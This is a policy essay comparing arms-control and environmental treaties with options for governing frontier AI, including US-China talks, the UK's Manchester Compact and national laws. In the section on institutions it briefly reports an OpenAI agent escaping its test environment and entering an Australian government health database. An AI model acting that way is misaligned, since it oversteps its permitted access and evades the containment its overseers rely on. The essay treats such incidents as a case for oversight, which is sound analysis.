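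The nuclear non-proliferation treaty, in force since 1970, shows that a country can be caught breaking a treaty and still not be stopped. North Korea joined in 1985. In 1992 inspectors' samples suggested that it had made more plutonium than it had declared. It refused inspectors access to two suspected waste sites and announced in 1993 that it would leave the treaty. It suspended that decision after talks with the United States, but withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept its weapons, even though detection, attribution and judgement had all worked. The treaty has still done much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and 191 states have joined it. Nuclear technology resembles AI in that its civilian and dangerous uses share much of their equipment, and a country that leaves a treaty keeps what it has learned. Scher and colleagues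 would therefore make a departing member surrender its chips first, though a government as determined as North Korea's would refuse. Enforcement is harder for AI in other respects, because plutonium leaves traces that inspectors can find years later and a bomb programme usually takes long enough for diplomats to respond, while a secret training run might be over in weeks.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. International inspectors oversaw the removal of the 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it declared, but it had not declared everything. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun. A joint team from the UN and the treaty's organisation blamed the Syrian government, and Russia then vetoed an extension of the team's mandate. In 2018 the treaty's members voted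 to let their organisation name those responsible for attacks, a decision no single country could veto. Three years later they suspended Syria's voting rights, a mild penalty. An AI forum could likewise let a body in which no country has a veto name those who break its rules. Inspections would be difficult for a similar reason, because ordinary data centres can train forbidden models much as ordinary factories can make chemical weapons. But an illegal model may leave no public sign until someone uses it, whereas a chemical attack leaves victims and contaminated soil as evidence.

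The Montreal Protocol had more success. Its members had to stop trading in ozone-damaging chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out lost suppliers and customers. A fund paid for poorer members to switch to substitutes. By 2009 every UN member had joined. Enforcement also worked reasonably well. When emissions of one banned gas rose after 2012, scientists used air-monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. AI chips also come from a handful of suppliers, so a ban on sales to non-members could persuade most countries to join an AI treaty. It would have less effect on the United States and China, which have their own chip industries. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes for the banned chemicals, but frontier AI has no substitute,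 so a country that stopped developing it would be giving up much more.

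## What is the case against a world body?

Even a world body that could enforce its decisions might be a bad idea. Some critics expect it to be too slow or too timid to affect AI, and others fear it would be too powerful. The US government thinks a world body would take decisions away from nations and hold back American companies. Still others accept that AI could transform society but think governments should focus on preparing for it at home.

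### Treaties are slow

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models less than two weeks after their chief executives backed a slower pace, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). The UN moves more slowly than the companies. Tony Oweke, who helped create the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, told Stokel-Walker that governments cannot review those bodies, and perhaps give them more power, until 2027 or 2028.

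Treaties usually take even longer. The last column of the table shows how many times the capacity of AI agents would double in the same time at the rate the Scientific Panel found, once every four to seven months.

| Subject | Talks began | Text agreed | In force | Time taken | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early notice of nuclear accidents | July 1986 | September 1986 | October 1986 | 3 months | Fewer than 1 |
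| Ozone (Montreal Protocol) | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 2 years | 4 to 6 |
| Nuclear non-proliferation | August 1965 | June 1968 | March 1970 | 4½ years | 8 to 14 |
| Chemical weapons | March 1980 | September 1992 | April 1997 | 17 years | 29 to 51 |
| Council of Europe's AI convention | April 2022 | May 2024 | Not by August 2026 | Over 4 years | 7 to 13 |
| Autonomous weapons | May 2014 | No text | No treaty | 12½ years so far | 21 to 38 |

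The starting dates are partly a matter of choice, since governments had discussed the spread of nuclear weapons for years before the first draft treaty. Nobody knows how long the AI trend will last, so the larger numbers are not forecasts. But even the Montreal Protocol, which was quick for a major treaty, took long enough for at least four doublings. The Council of Europe's convention took roughly two years just to negotiate, according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), and fewer than sixty states took part.

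Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, are the most discouraging case. The 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed them in Geneva since 2014, and Guterres had asked for a binding treaty by 2026. In November 2026 the parties failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate one and settled for more talks (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers, including the United States and Russia. The convention works by consensus, so either country could have blocked anything stronger.

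Most of this delay comes from disagreement rather than procedure. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, diplomats took less than a month to draft a convention on reporting nuclear accidents, and it was in force six months after the explosion. It required governments only to warn other countries about fallout that might cross a border. A serious AI accident could lead to a similar convention on reporting, but governments probably would not agree to limit training as quickly, because they would have to give up much more.

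Negotiating without reluctant states also saves time. Supporters of a ban on landmines gave up on the Geneva convention in 1996 and had a separate treaty in force by March 1999, though the United States, Russia and China have never joined it.

A framework treaty offers another way to keep up. When the parties to the Montreal Protocol vote to tighten an existing limit, the new limit binds all of them about six months later without another round of ratification. An AI treaty could likewise set the procedure once and let a standing body set the limits. That body would be faster because it could bind states that voted against a decision, but other critics fear that power.

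A body that only gathers evidence can already move fairly quickly. The Scientific Panel described OpenAI's July accident in a brief published as the General Assembly opened in September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Two months is a long wait for anyone with the same security weakness, but it is much shorter than the wait for an annual report.

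### The fear of world government

Philosophers worried about world government long before AI existed. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant preferred a league of free states to a single world state. He thought laws lose force as the territory they cover grows, so a world state would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. John Rawls agreed in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) that a world state would be either a despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil strife.

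The economist Bryan Caplan explained in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) why a global despotism might last. Outsiders have helped to end most totalitarian governments. Foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany, and Soviet leaders lost confidence partly because they could see that the West was richer. A world government would face no foreign armies or richer rivals. Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. He raised this to 25 per cent if only one country was left and lowered it to 0.1 per cent if the number of countries did not shrink. He admitted that these figures are guesses, but the logic behind them is sound.

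A world body for AI would not be a world government, since it would have no army and could not tax anyone. Rawls himself accepted international organisations with limited tasks, such as keeping trade fair. But a body that could stop AI development everywhere would need records of where every large group of chips was and some way to punish countries that disobeyed. Whoever controlled the body could use these powers to forbid rivals' systems and approve their own, and could use its information about chips to watch researchers and companies that had nothing to do with dangerous AI.

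Interpol, which helps the world's police forces find suspects, shows that a narrow mandate does not always prevent abuse. Its constitution forbids it to take part in political cases, but governments including Russia's have used its notices to pursue critics who had fled abroad. Interpol now screens requests more carefully, which has reduced the abuse but not ended it.

Even an honest world body would make mistakes, and its mistakes would apply everywhere. The sedative thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957. An American official, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. The drug caused serious birth defects in 10,000 or more children, very few of them American. If a single world regulator had made the same decision as West Germany, many more children would have been harmed, and there would have been no unaffected country for comparison.

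Separate decisions are less useful when one country's mistake harms everybody. Suppose ten developers each assess a dangerous system, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe to release. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. A single body with the same error rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of releasing it. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016.

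When a system is safe and useful, independent developers have the advantage instead. If the chance of wrongly rejecting it is also 5 per cent, a single body would keep it from the whole world one time in twenty, while ten independent developers would almost never all reject it. In practice, developers copy one another's reasoning, so their errors are not independent and the gap is smaller in both cases. Central control therefore makes most sense for the few systems that could cause a worldwide disaster, and very little sense for the rest.

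That suggests a narrow mandate, and there are ways to keep it narrow. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a draft treaty on its website. Under *Article XIV*, an amendment to the treaty's main text needs the support of a third of the parties to be considered, and it fails if any party votes against it. One government could therefore stop all the others from giving the agency new powers or taking existing ones away, so the rule protects against gradual expansion better than against abuse of the powers the agency already has.

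An expiry date would deal with that problem, because a body that must win renewal every five years has to keep its members' confidence. Dividing its powers would also help. In nuclear matters, inspectors report what they find, a board of governments judges it, and the Security Council decides on penalties, so nobody controls the whole process. But dividing powers adds delay, which a determined government can exploit, as North Korea has shown.

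Power might also become concentrated without a world body. When Yoshua Bengio addressed the Security Council in September, he named the concentration of power as one of three major threats from AI, alongside catastrophic misuse and loss of control, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). A company or government that won a decisive lead in AI would have no set limit on how long it held power and no obligation to share control. Whether the fear of world government is a good reason to reject a strong AI body depends largely on how likely anyone is to win such a lead.

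### Sovereignty and the lead over China

The US government has objected to global governance of AI at the UN two years in a row. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any attempt by international bodies to "assert centralized control" (Axios, 2025). According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, he also called existential risk an "ideological fixation" and wanted American AI to become the global benchmark.

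On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the General Assembly that proposals for international oversight of AI were a "globalist scheme" to control the technology. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Trump refused to stifle a technology he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution. Trump also said the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would stay ahead. The next day Kratsios told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

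The best argument in these statements is the one about local needs. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, said that AI governance has to serve the interests of particular people and so "must be local". He favours rules written for each sector and use. This argument is convincing for much of what AI does. India and Denmark, for example, may reasonably want different rules for AI in schools, and their voters should be able to change them. But the argument doesn't persuade for a system that can break into foreign computers or help someone design a virus, because the people it harms may live under a government that had no part in regulating it.

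US officials seem to accept part of this. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports he was open to working more closely with other countries on some technology and cyber issues. In September the United States made a narrow deal with China on AI incidents. It is therefore willing to cooperate as long as no international body governs that cooperation.

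Helberg offers other countries "innovation sovereignty", which he defines in IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) as the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs through partnerships among free-market economies, without rebuilding the whole supply chain at home. This could well bring useful technology to countries that cannot build it. But a country that relied on American chips and models would still depend on decisions made in Washington, where it has no vote, whereas it would have one in a world body.

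Other powerful states also guard their sovereignty. Russia's deputy ambassador told the Security Council in September that each state should decide on its own controls over AI and that any dialogue must rest on consensus, Xinhua reported. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said at the same meeting that all countries should be free to choose their AI technology, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). When more than 20 mostly European leaders called for binding safety measures that month, neither Washington nor Beijing supported them. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) describes the US government and its allies as isolated in wanting development to accelerate without ground rules. They are isolated in their attitude to safety, but less so in refusing to be bound by international rules.

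Trump's argument about competition is strong against a limit that only the United States would obey, but weaker against one that also bound China. A verified freeze would preserve the American lead, while an open race might not. The argument therefore depends on whether inspectors could catch a secret Chinese project and whether losing the lead would be worse than the accidents a race might cause.

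American critics of regulation also suspect the motives of companies that ask for it. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen argued that some AI executives wanted rules that would protect them from start-ups and open-source competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing "regulatory capture" by spreading fear. Licensing costs do burden small companies more. If the paperwork for a licence costs $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.1% of that, while a start-up may spend its entire budget. A worldwide licence would be worse than a national one, because a company that found the rules unfair could not move to a country without them.

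Whether frontier rules serve incumbents depends on how governments write them. Requiring a licence for every commercial model would mostly hurt small companies. A limit on only the largest training runs would mostly hurt the leading companies, since only they can afford such runs, but it would also stop others from overtaking them. The companies' motives are hard to judge from outside. Sam Altman told the Security Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", but a company hoping for a licence that suited it might say the same. Governments should look at which companies a rule would burden and which it would exempt.

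### The cost of waiting

About 62 million people die each year, and if AI can cure diseases, stopping it will lead to more deaths. Nick Bostrom made this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and found that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting when judged by the interests of people alive today. On many assumptions, he favoured developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

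Whether a delay would save lives overall depends on how much it lowers the chance of catastrophe and how many deaths AI would otherwise prevent. Suppose superintelligence would either kill all 8.2 billion people or prevent every death from then on. During a one-year delay, 62 million people would die, about 0.76 per cent of humanity. The delay would save more lives than were lost if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.76 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, a reduction of about 0.08 points would be enough.

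A year of good safety research might easily do that, but a tenth year might not, because researchers will probably find the easier improvements first. The calculation therefore supports a short pause with serious research and counts against a long pause without it. It leaves out future generations, who would never exist after a catastrophe. Including them would justify much longer delays. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is already below 0.08 per cent would not want to wait even a year in either case.

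A pause in training may do less harm in practice, because existing models would stay in use. New medicines also have to pass clinical trials, which take years however the drug was designed. If trials are the main bottleneck, a one-year pause in frontier training would delay cures by less than a year. The economic cost is also uncertain. If frontier development alone would have added one percentage point a year to world growth, a three-year halt would leave world output about 3 per cent lower than otherwise, a loss of more than $3 trillion a year. But businesses are still at an early stage of adopting existing models, so much of that growth might come anyway.

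Golden rice shows the harm that open-ended caution can do. Scientists announced it in 2000 as a crop whose extra vitamin A could prevent blindness and death among poor children. In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve it for planting, but a court there withdrew permission in 2024. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that a decade of delay had led to the loss of 1.4 million years of healthy life in India alone. Regulation was only partly responsible for the delay, since early versions contained too little of the nutrient and later ones had poor yields. Still, most of the crop's opponents were never themselves at risk of the blindness it could prevent.

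Poorer countries could suffer most from a freeze in AI too. The countries that already have large data centres and strong models would keep them, while everyone else would have promised not to catch up. India made this complaint about the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which recognised five nuclear powers and asked all other countries not to acquire nuclear weapons. Jaswant Singh, soon to be India's foreign minister, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid" in 1998. India never joined the treaty, and it built its own bombs.

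The comparison is less damaging for a short pause. Most poorer countries are far behind the frontier, and a pause would give them time to adopt models that already exist. Without one, the gap might widen every year. But under a permanent freeze, a country that could later have built its own frontier systems would lose that chance. Governments that wanted poorer countries to accept a long limit would have to share the benefits of existing systems, much as the ozone fund paid for substitute chemicals. They would also have to agree in advance on who could develop AI once the limit ended.

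### Are institutions the real bottleneck?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, offer a reason to think a world body is the wrong priority. They regard AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects on society will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast the technology improves. On this view, the most important work lies in hospitals, courts and regulators, and alignment is only one of many defences. They call resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected of these.

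Their essay announces a research organisation and does not attack world bodies as such, but its argument counts against making a world body the centre of AI policy. If change arrives gradually, national institutions will have time to adapt. Much of what makes a country resilient is also local, including backup systems in hospitals and staff who know how to use them. A minister with limited time and money might do more good by improving these than by attending meetings in Geneva.

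In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without acting on their own. Electricity also shows how slow adoption can be. The economic historian Paul David found that American factories took about forty years after the first power stations opened to reorganise their work around electric motors, and that most of the productivity gains came only then.

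Adoption is slow because people have to decide to use a technology and change their habits. But an attacker, or an AI agent that has escaped from its test environment, can do harm without the victim adopting anything. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Slow adoption of AI by Australia's institutions did not slow the agent down. Better security might have kept it out, which supports the case for resilience, but Australia could not inspect the American company that had built it.

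Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, recognises another limit to the argument: the comparison with normal technology may fail if the trend breaks, for example because AI systems begin to improve themselves. Kapoor and colleagues plan to test for this regularly. In their first results, frontier agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Agents have since become more capable, and the AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* believed research could soon be automated.

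Kapoor and colleagues also agree that slowing change can provide valuable time. But they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake, citing as an example the resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. A short pause while governments strengthened their institutions would be consistent with that position. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, similarly told Stokel-Walker that countries should do whatever they can at national level and leave the UN the problems that cross borders, such as monitoring AI incidents.

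### Do meetings replace rules?

Another objection is that international meetings may achieve nothing. Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, describes "AI summit pageantry", in which leaders gather, issue symbolic declarations and obscure the need for enforceable rules. A summit could leave the world worse off than no summit at all if it convinces voters that governments have dealt with the problem. Csernatoni wants more international regulation and Kratsios wants less, but Kratsios has also dismissed some international efforts as purely symbolic.

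Four months before the Paris summit, she warned that its focus on economic growth could push safety aside, and it did. Talk about AI has also grown much faster than binding law. At the General Assembly in 2026, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, but no worldwide treaty yet limits what a developer may build.

That is not enough to show that meetings relieve the pressure for real rules. Governments would have to legislate less because of a summit, and the evidence from Europe suggests otherwise. The EU finished negotiating its AI Act a month after Bletchley and brought it into force less than three months after Seoul. Its code of practice for the most capable models, published in 2025, calls for written safety frameworks much like those companies had promised in Seoul. The EU had begun work on the Act years earlier, so the summits did not cause it. But they did not prevent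 it either, and a voluntary promise may have made the later requirement easier to accept.

The ozone and climate treaties are a better test of what happens over decades. The ozone convention of 1985 set no limits on any chemical, but two years later the same governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which did. The climate convention of 1992 also began without binding limits, and yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than 60 per cent. After three decades of meetings, the 2026 climate conference ended without a final agreement, according to Carnegie Europe. This doesn't prove that the meetings did harm, because emissions might have risen even more without them.

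The difference probably lies in what followed the first meeting. Ozone negotiators had a date for further talks, a short list of chemicals, and manufacturers that were developing substitutes. Governments that oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons have defended the Geneva forum as the proper place for the subject while blocking progress there. This is the clearest case of meetings taking the place of rules. It suggests that a forum should have a deadline after which its supporters can take the matter elsewhere.

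Csernatoni still wants governments to meet, but she wants each body to have a clear task and summits to lead to binding agreements. Her criticism is therefore an argument against a weak world congress and for a stronger one.

### Which objections apply to a forum without binding power?

| Objection | A body that only studies and discusses | A body that can bind its members |
|---|---|---|
| Too slow | Weak, because experts can report within months | Strong, unless the treaty lets the body adjust its own limits |
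| Too powerful | Barely applies | Strong, especially if it can inspect and punish |
| Violates sovereignty | Weak in law, though Washington fears a gradual drift | Strong for local uses of AI, weaker for cross-border dangers |
| Helps China or the incumbents | Weak | Depends on whether rivals are bound too, and on who is exempt |
| Delays benefits | Only the cost of staff and travel | Grows with the length of any pause |
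| Unnecessary | Moderate, because it competes for officials' time | Strong if change is gradual, weak if AI starts to improve itself |
| A substitute for action | Strong | Weak, unless members ignore its decisions |

Only two of the objections have much force against every kind of world body. One is that ministers and officials have limited time, which they could spend on hospitals and power grids instead. The other is Kratsios's warning that a harmless forum might later become a powerful one.

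Such drift does happen. The world trade agreement of 1947 began as a provisional arrangement among 23 countries and became the World Trade Organization in 1995, with binding rulings on disputes. But the members had to negotiate and ratify that change, and the United States later stopped the organisation's appeal court from working by refusing to approve new judges. A powerful state that joins an AI forum would have similar opportunities to stop it from growing. Smaller states have less protection, because they may come to depend on the forum for technology or money and be unable to leave when its demands increase.

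## Could smaller agreements do the job?

The United States rejects global governance of AI, yet in September 2026 it agreed with China to set up a channel for AI incidents. Britain wants the G20's members to agree on AI safety in 2027. Governments can also pass similar laws without an agreement, and officials and scientists can work together before their leaders do. If these smaller efforts dealt with the main dangers, nobody would have to trust a world body.

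### The United States and China

Donald Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that their delegations discussed guardrails for the most powerful models in Beijing in May and planned a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting them. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said China was interested in talking because the United States was ahead. Specialists disagreed about the talks' value. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising, while the introduction to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

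The September summit in Washington produced the incident channel and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to use that term, but Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), China's official report, used "artificial intelligence".

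Neither text defines an incident. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), it is also unclear what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November the governments had not said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

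A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a better model than the Cold War hotline. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. An AI version could require notice of a few named events, such as an agent escaping from a test or breaking into the other country's computers. It would also depend on the other side answering. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

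When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that AI needed "minimum guardrails", but Trump told NBC that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and not to let AI act autonomously in major military actions (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes further than the 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But China's published account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)), and a promise that only one side has described in detail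 is easy to reinterpret later.

Three days before the meeting, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new limits to test the thaw between the two countries. The leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

The case for a two-country agreement is that the United States and China have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. Two governments can also bargain faster than 193, and each has intelligence services able to watch the other. The United States and the Soviet Union limited the world's largest nuclear arsenals through treaties between themselves. A similar treaty on AI would legally bind both countries, but two-thirds of the US senators present would have to approve it. The 2026 promises are political, so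 Trump could make them without the Senate's approval, and his successor could drop them just as easily.

Other countries have good reasons to object to a deal between only the United States and China. A channel between Washington and Beijing would not have obliged anyone to warn Australia when an OpenAI agent got into its health statistics in June. The two powers will also protect themselves first. Both fear that terrorists will get hold of dangerous models, so they may well cooperate to prevent it, but neither needs the other's help to protect children from chatbots or to bring AI to African hospitals. They might even agree to keep the best systems for themselves and present this as a safety measure.

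These objections are strong if a two-country agreement is meant to be the whole of AI governance, but weak if it is only one part. Limits on American and Chinese developers would make Australia safer even if it had no say in them. The two governments could also easily forward incident warnings to any country affected.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, first proposed a global agreement on AI in September 2026, presenting Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He also said that governments, not technology companies, should make the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*). On 30 November he named the plan the Manchester Compact, after the city where Britain will host the G20's leaders in 2027.

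*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails under the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The last column of the table lists questions negotiators would have to answer before anyone could tell whether a company was complying.

| Guardrail | What Britain wants | What a usable standard would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in | Which tests prove this, and what happens to a model that fails |
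| Openness | Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly | What counts as an incident, and how many hours a company has to report it |
| Independent checks | Outside experts can check that developers are managing the risks | Whether experts can enter a company uninvited, and who pays them |
| Public benefit | AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Who counts as a bad actor, and whether companies may publish a powerful model's weights |

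Incident reporting is the easiest guardrail to turn into a rule. Britain plans to make operators of essential services, such as energy and water, report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, and it could propose a similar deadline for AI accidents. Human control is the hardest guardrail to turn into a rule because nobody has a reliable test for it.

Burnham's main worry is recursive self-improvement. He said AI might soon develop with little or no human involvement, in ways people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. Yet none of the guardrails expressly restricts this. A company could report its incidents, admit inspectors and still hand its research over to AI, unless the standard for human control ruled that out. Britain's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025) is to publish details of new international standards before the Miami summit. Whether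 those standards limit automated research will show how ambitious the Compact is.

The G20 has 19 member countries, plus the European Union and the African Union. It includes the United States, China, India, Japan and most other countries with significant AI companies, though Taiwan is not a member and the Netherlands belongs only through the European Union. The G20 makes decisions by consensus. The Compact would be a political promise until G20 members passed laws to carry it out.

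The G20 has persuaded countries to change their laws. In 2021 it endorsed a minimum tax of 15 per cent on the profits of large companies. The EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea enacted it, but the US Congress did not. In June 2025 the other G7 countries agreed to exempt American companies from its main provisions. The G20 can therefore spread a rule without a treaty, but the United States can stay out and bargain for an exemption. An exemption for American companies would ruin an agreement on frontier AI.

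Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead through the G20 but needs both the United States and China on board. So far neither has publicly committed. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, as Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. China is more open to common rules, and Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July. But Beijing may be less willing to let foreign experts check Chinese developers.

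The companies have at least supported the idea of principles. Two days before his announcement, Burnham questioned Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, about the risks, and has offered his institute's help with independent evaluations. In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, drafted after King Charles invited AI leaders to a meeting in Scotland (LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). These principles are separate from the Compact. They are voluntary, as were the Seoul commitments, which several companies were late to keep.

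Britain's position has another weakness. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement before it introduces an AI law, despite pressure from members of parliament. Waiting could spare companies two sets of rules. But Britain will be asking other governments for rules it does not have at home, and if the negotiations fail it will have neither an agreement nor a law. A short law on incident reporting would reduce that risk and give the G20 a text to copy.

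Before the G20's 2025 Johannesburg summit, Kenddrick Chan and Chris Alden of LSE IDEAS, a foreign policy think tank in London, expected a declaration there to show that the group could deliver practical convergence on AI. The United States boycotted the summit, and the other members adopted a declaration without it. Britain could likewise seek a compact without the United States in Manchester. This might still be useful for sharing incident reports, but it would not cover most frontier development.

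### Similar laws in different countries

The United States has most of the world's frontier computing power, so one American law limiting frontier AI might do more than a treaty that covered nearly the whole world but not the United States.

Amodei outlined such a law in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 30 November 2026. Frontier companies would have to assess their models' risks and submit to outside testing, and evaluators would work inside their laboratories. The government could block training runs it considered too dangerous. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one.

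The wait would matter more if AI research sped up. Suppose a company needs T days to build each new model with the help of the previous one, and the law adds a wait of W days. If the company can do nothing useful during the wait, it will develop models at T / (T + W) of its former pace. With a wait of 75 days, a company that needs a year for each model would keep about 83 per cent of its pace, while one that needs 60 days would keep about 44 per cent. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because people and older models would keep working. A company might also release several slightly better models to avoid having a "much stronger" one, so the law would have to measure improvement over a longer period.

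Amodei's outline is not law, and the current American scheme for early access to models is voluntary. The EU already has binding duties for developers of general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Since 2023, China has required companies to register public chatbots that could influence opinion and to pass a security assessment, though the rules mainly cover what the chatbots may say. All three systems call for companies to assess their models, but they do not yet share a definition of dangerous AI.

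A national law can still affect people in other countries, for example through licensing. If a government allows only licensed models on its market, a foreign company has to meet its standards to sell there. The EU's rules work on this principle, since they apply to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. Such rules work well against a company that needs the customers, but hardly at all against a model whose weights anyone can download or a government that develops AI for its own use.

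Export controls reach further, because American rules can cover even chips made in Taiwan if the factories rely on American designs, software or equipment. A rule announced in November 2026 also restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where they could otherwise rent computing power. The United States could also make safety a condition of buying chips, for instance by requiring a data centre in the Gulf to report large training runs. But every use of this power gives China another reason to make its own chips. Bessent said China had ordered few of the H200 chips it could buy under licence because it was building its own supply chain, though he thought China was probably many years behind. The United States would do best to attach safety conditions soon, while buyers still need its chips.

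Governments could also recognise each other's tests. If Japan accepted a British evaluation of a model, the developer would not have to repeat it, and countries without expert evaluators could rely on those that had them. Aviation regulators have worked like this for decades, but this can fail. Most countries had relied heavily on the American regulator's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. European officials then insisted on their own review before the 737 MAX could fly again in Europe. An AI agreement of this kind should let any country demand a second test when it has doubts.

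Each legislature has to pass its own law and can later repeal it. Governments don't promise each other that they will keep their rules, so a country that fears falling behind may weaken its own. American and European laws could become similar within a few years and still do nothing about a secret Chinese project, and a Chinese law would not reassure the American government. Similar laws are most useful where companies are the main danger and governments have little reason to cheat.

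### Officials and scientists

The network of government AI safety and security institutes is further along than any of the three approaches above, partly because it requires so little of governments. Its members include the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the EU. In the network's first joint exercise, in 2024, American, British and Singaporean specialists tested Meta's Llama 3.1 model to learn how to carry out evaluations together. This work is necessary because a limit on dangerous models needs a test that gives the same result in London and Singapore.

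The network needs no parliamentary approval and cannot bind anyone. China was not a founding member, and in February 2025 Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as their counterpart to the foreign institutes. Burnham has offered the British institute's expertise to other countries, which could help governments that have no evaluators of their own. China might be harder to include, since the institutes study cyberattacks and other subjects that their governments keep secret.

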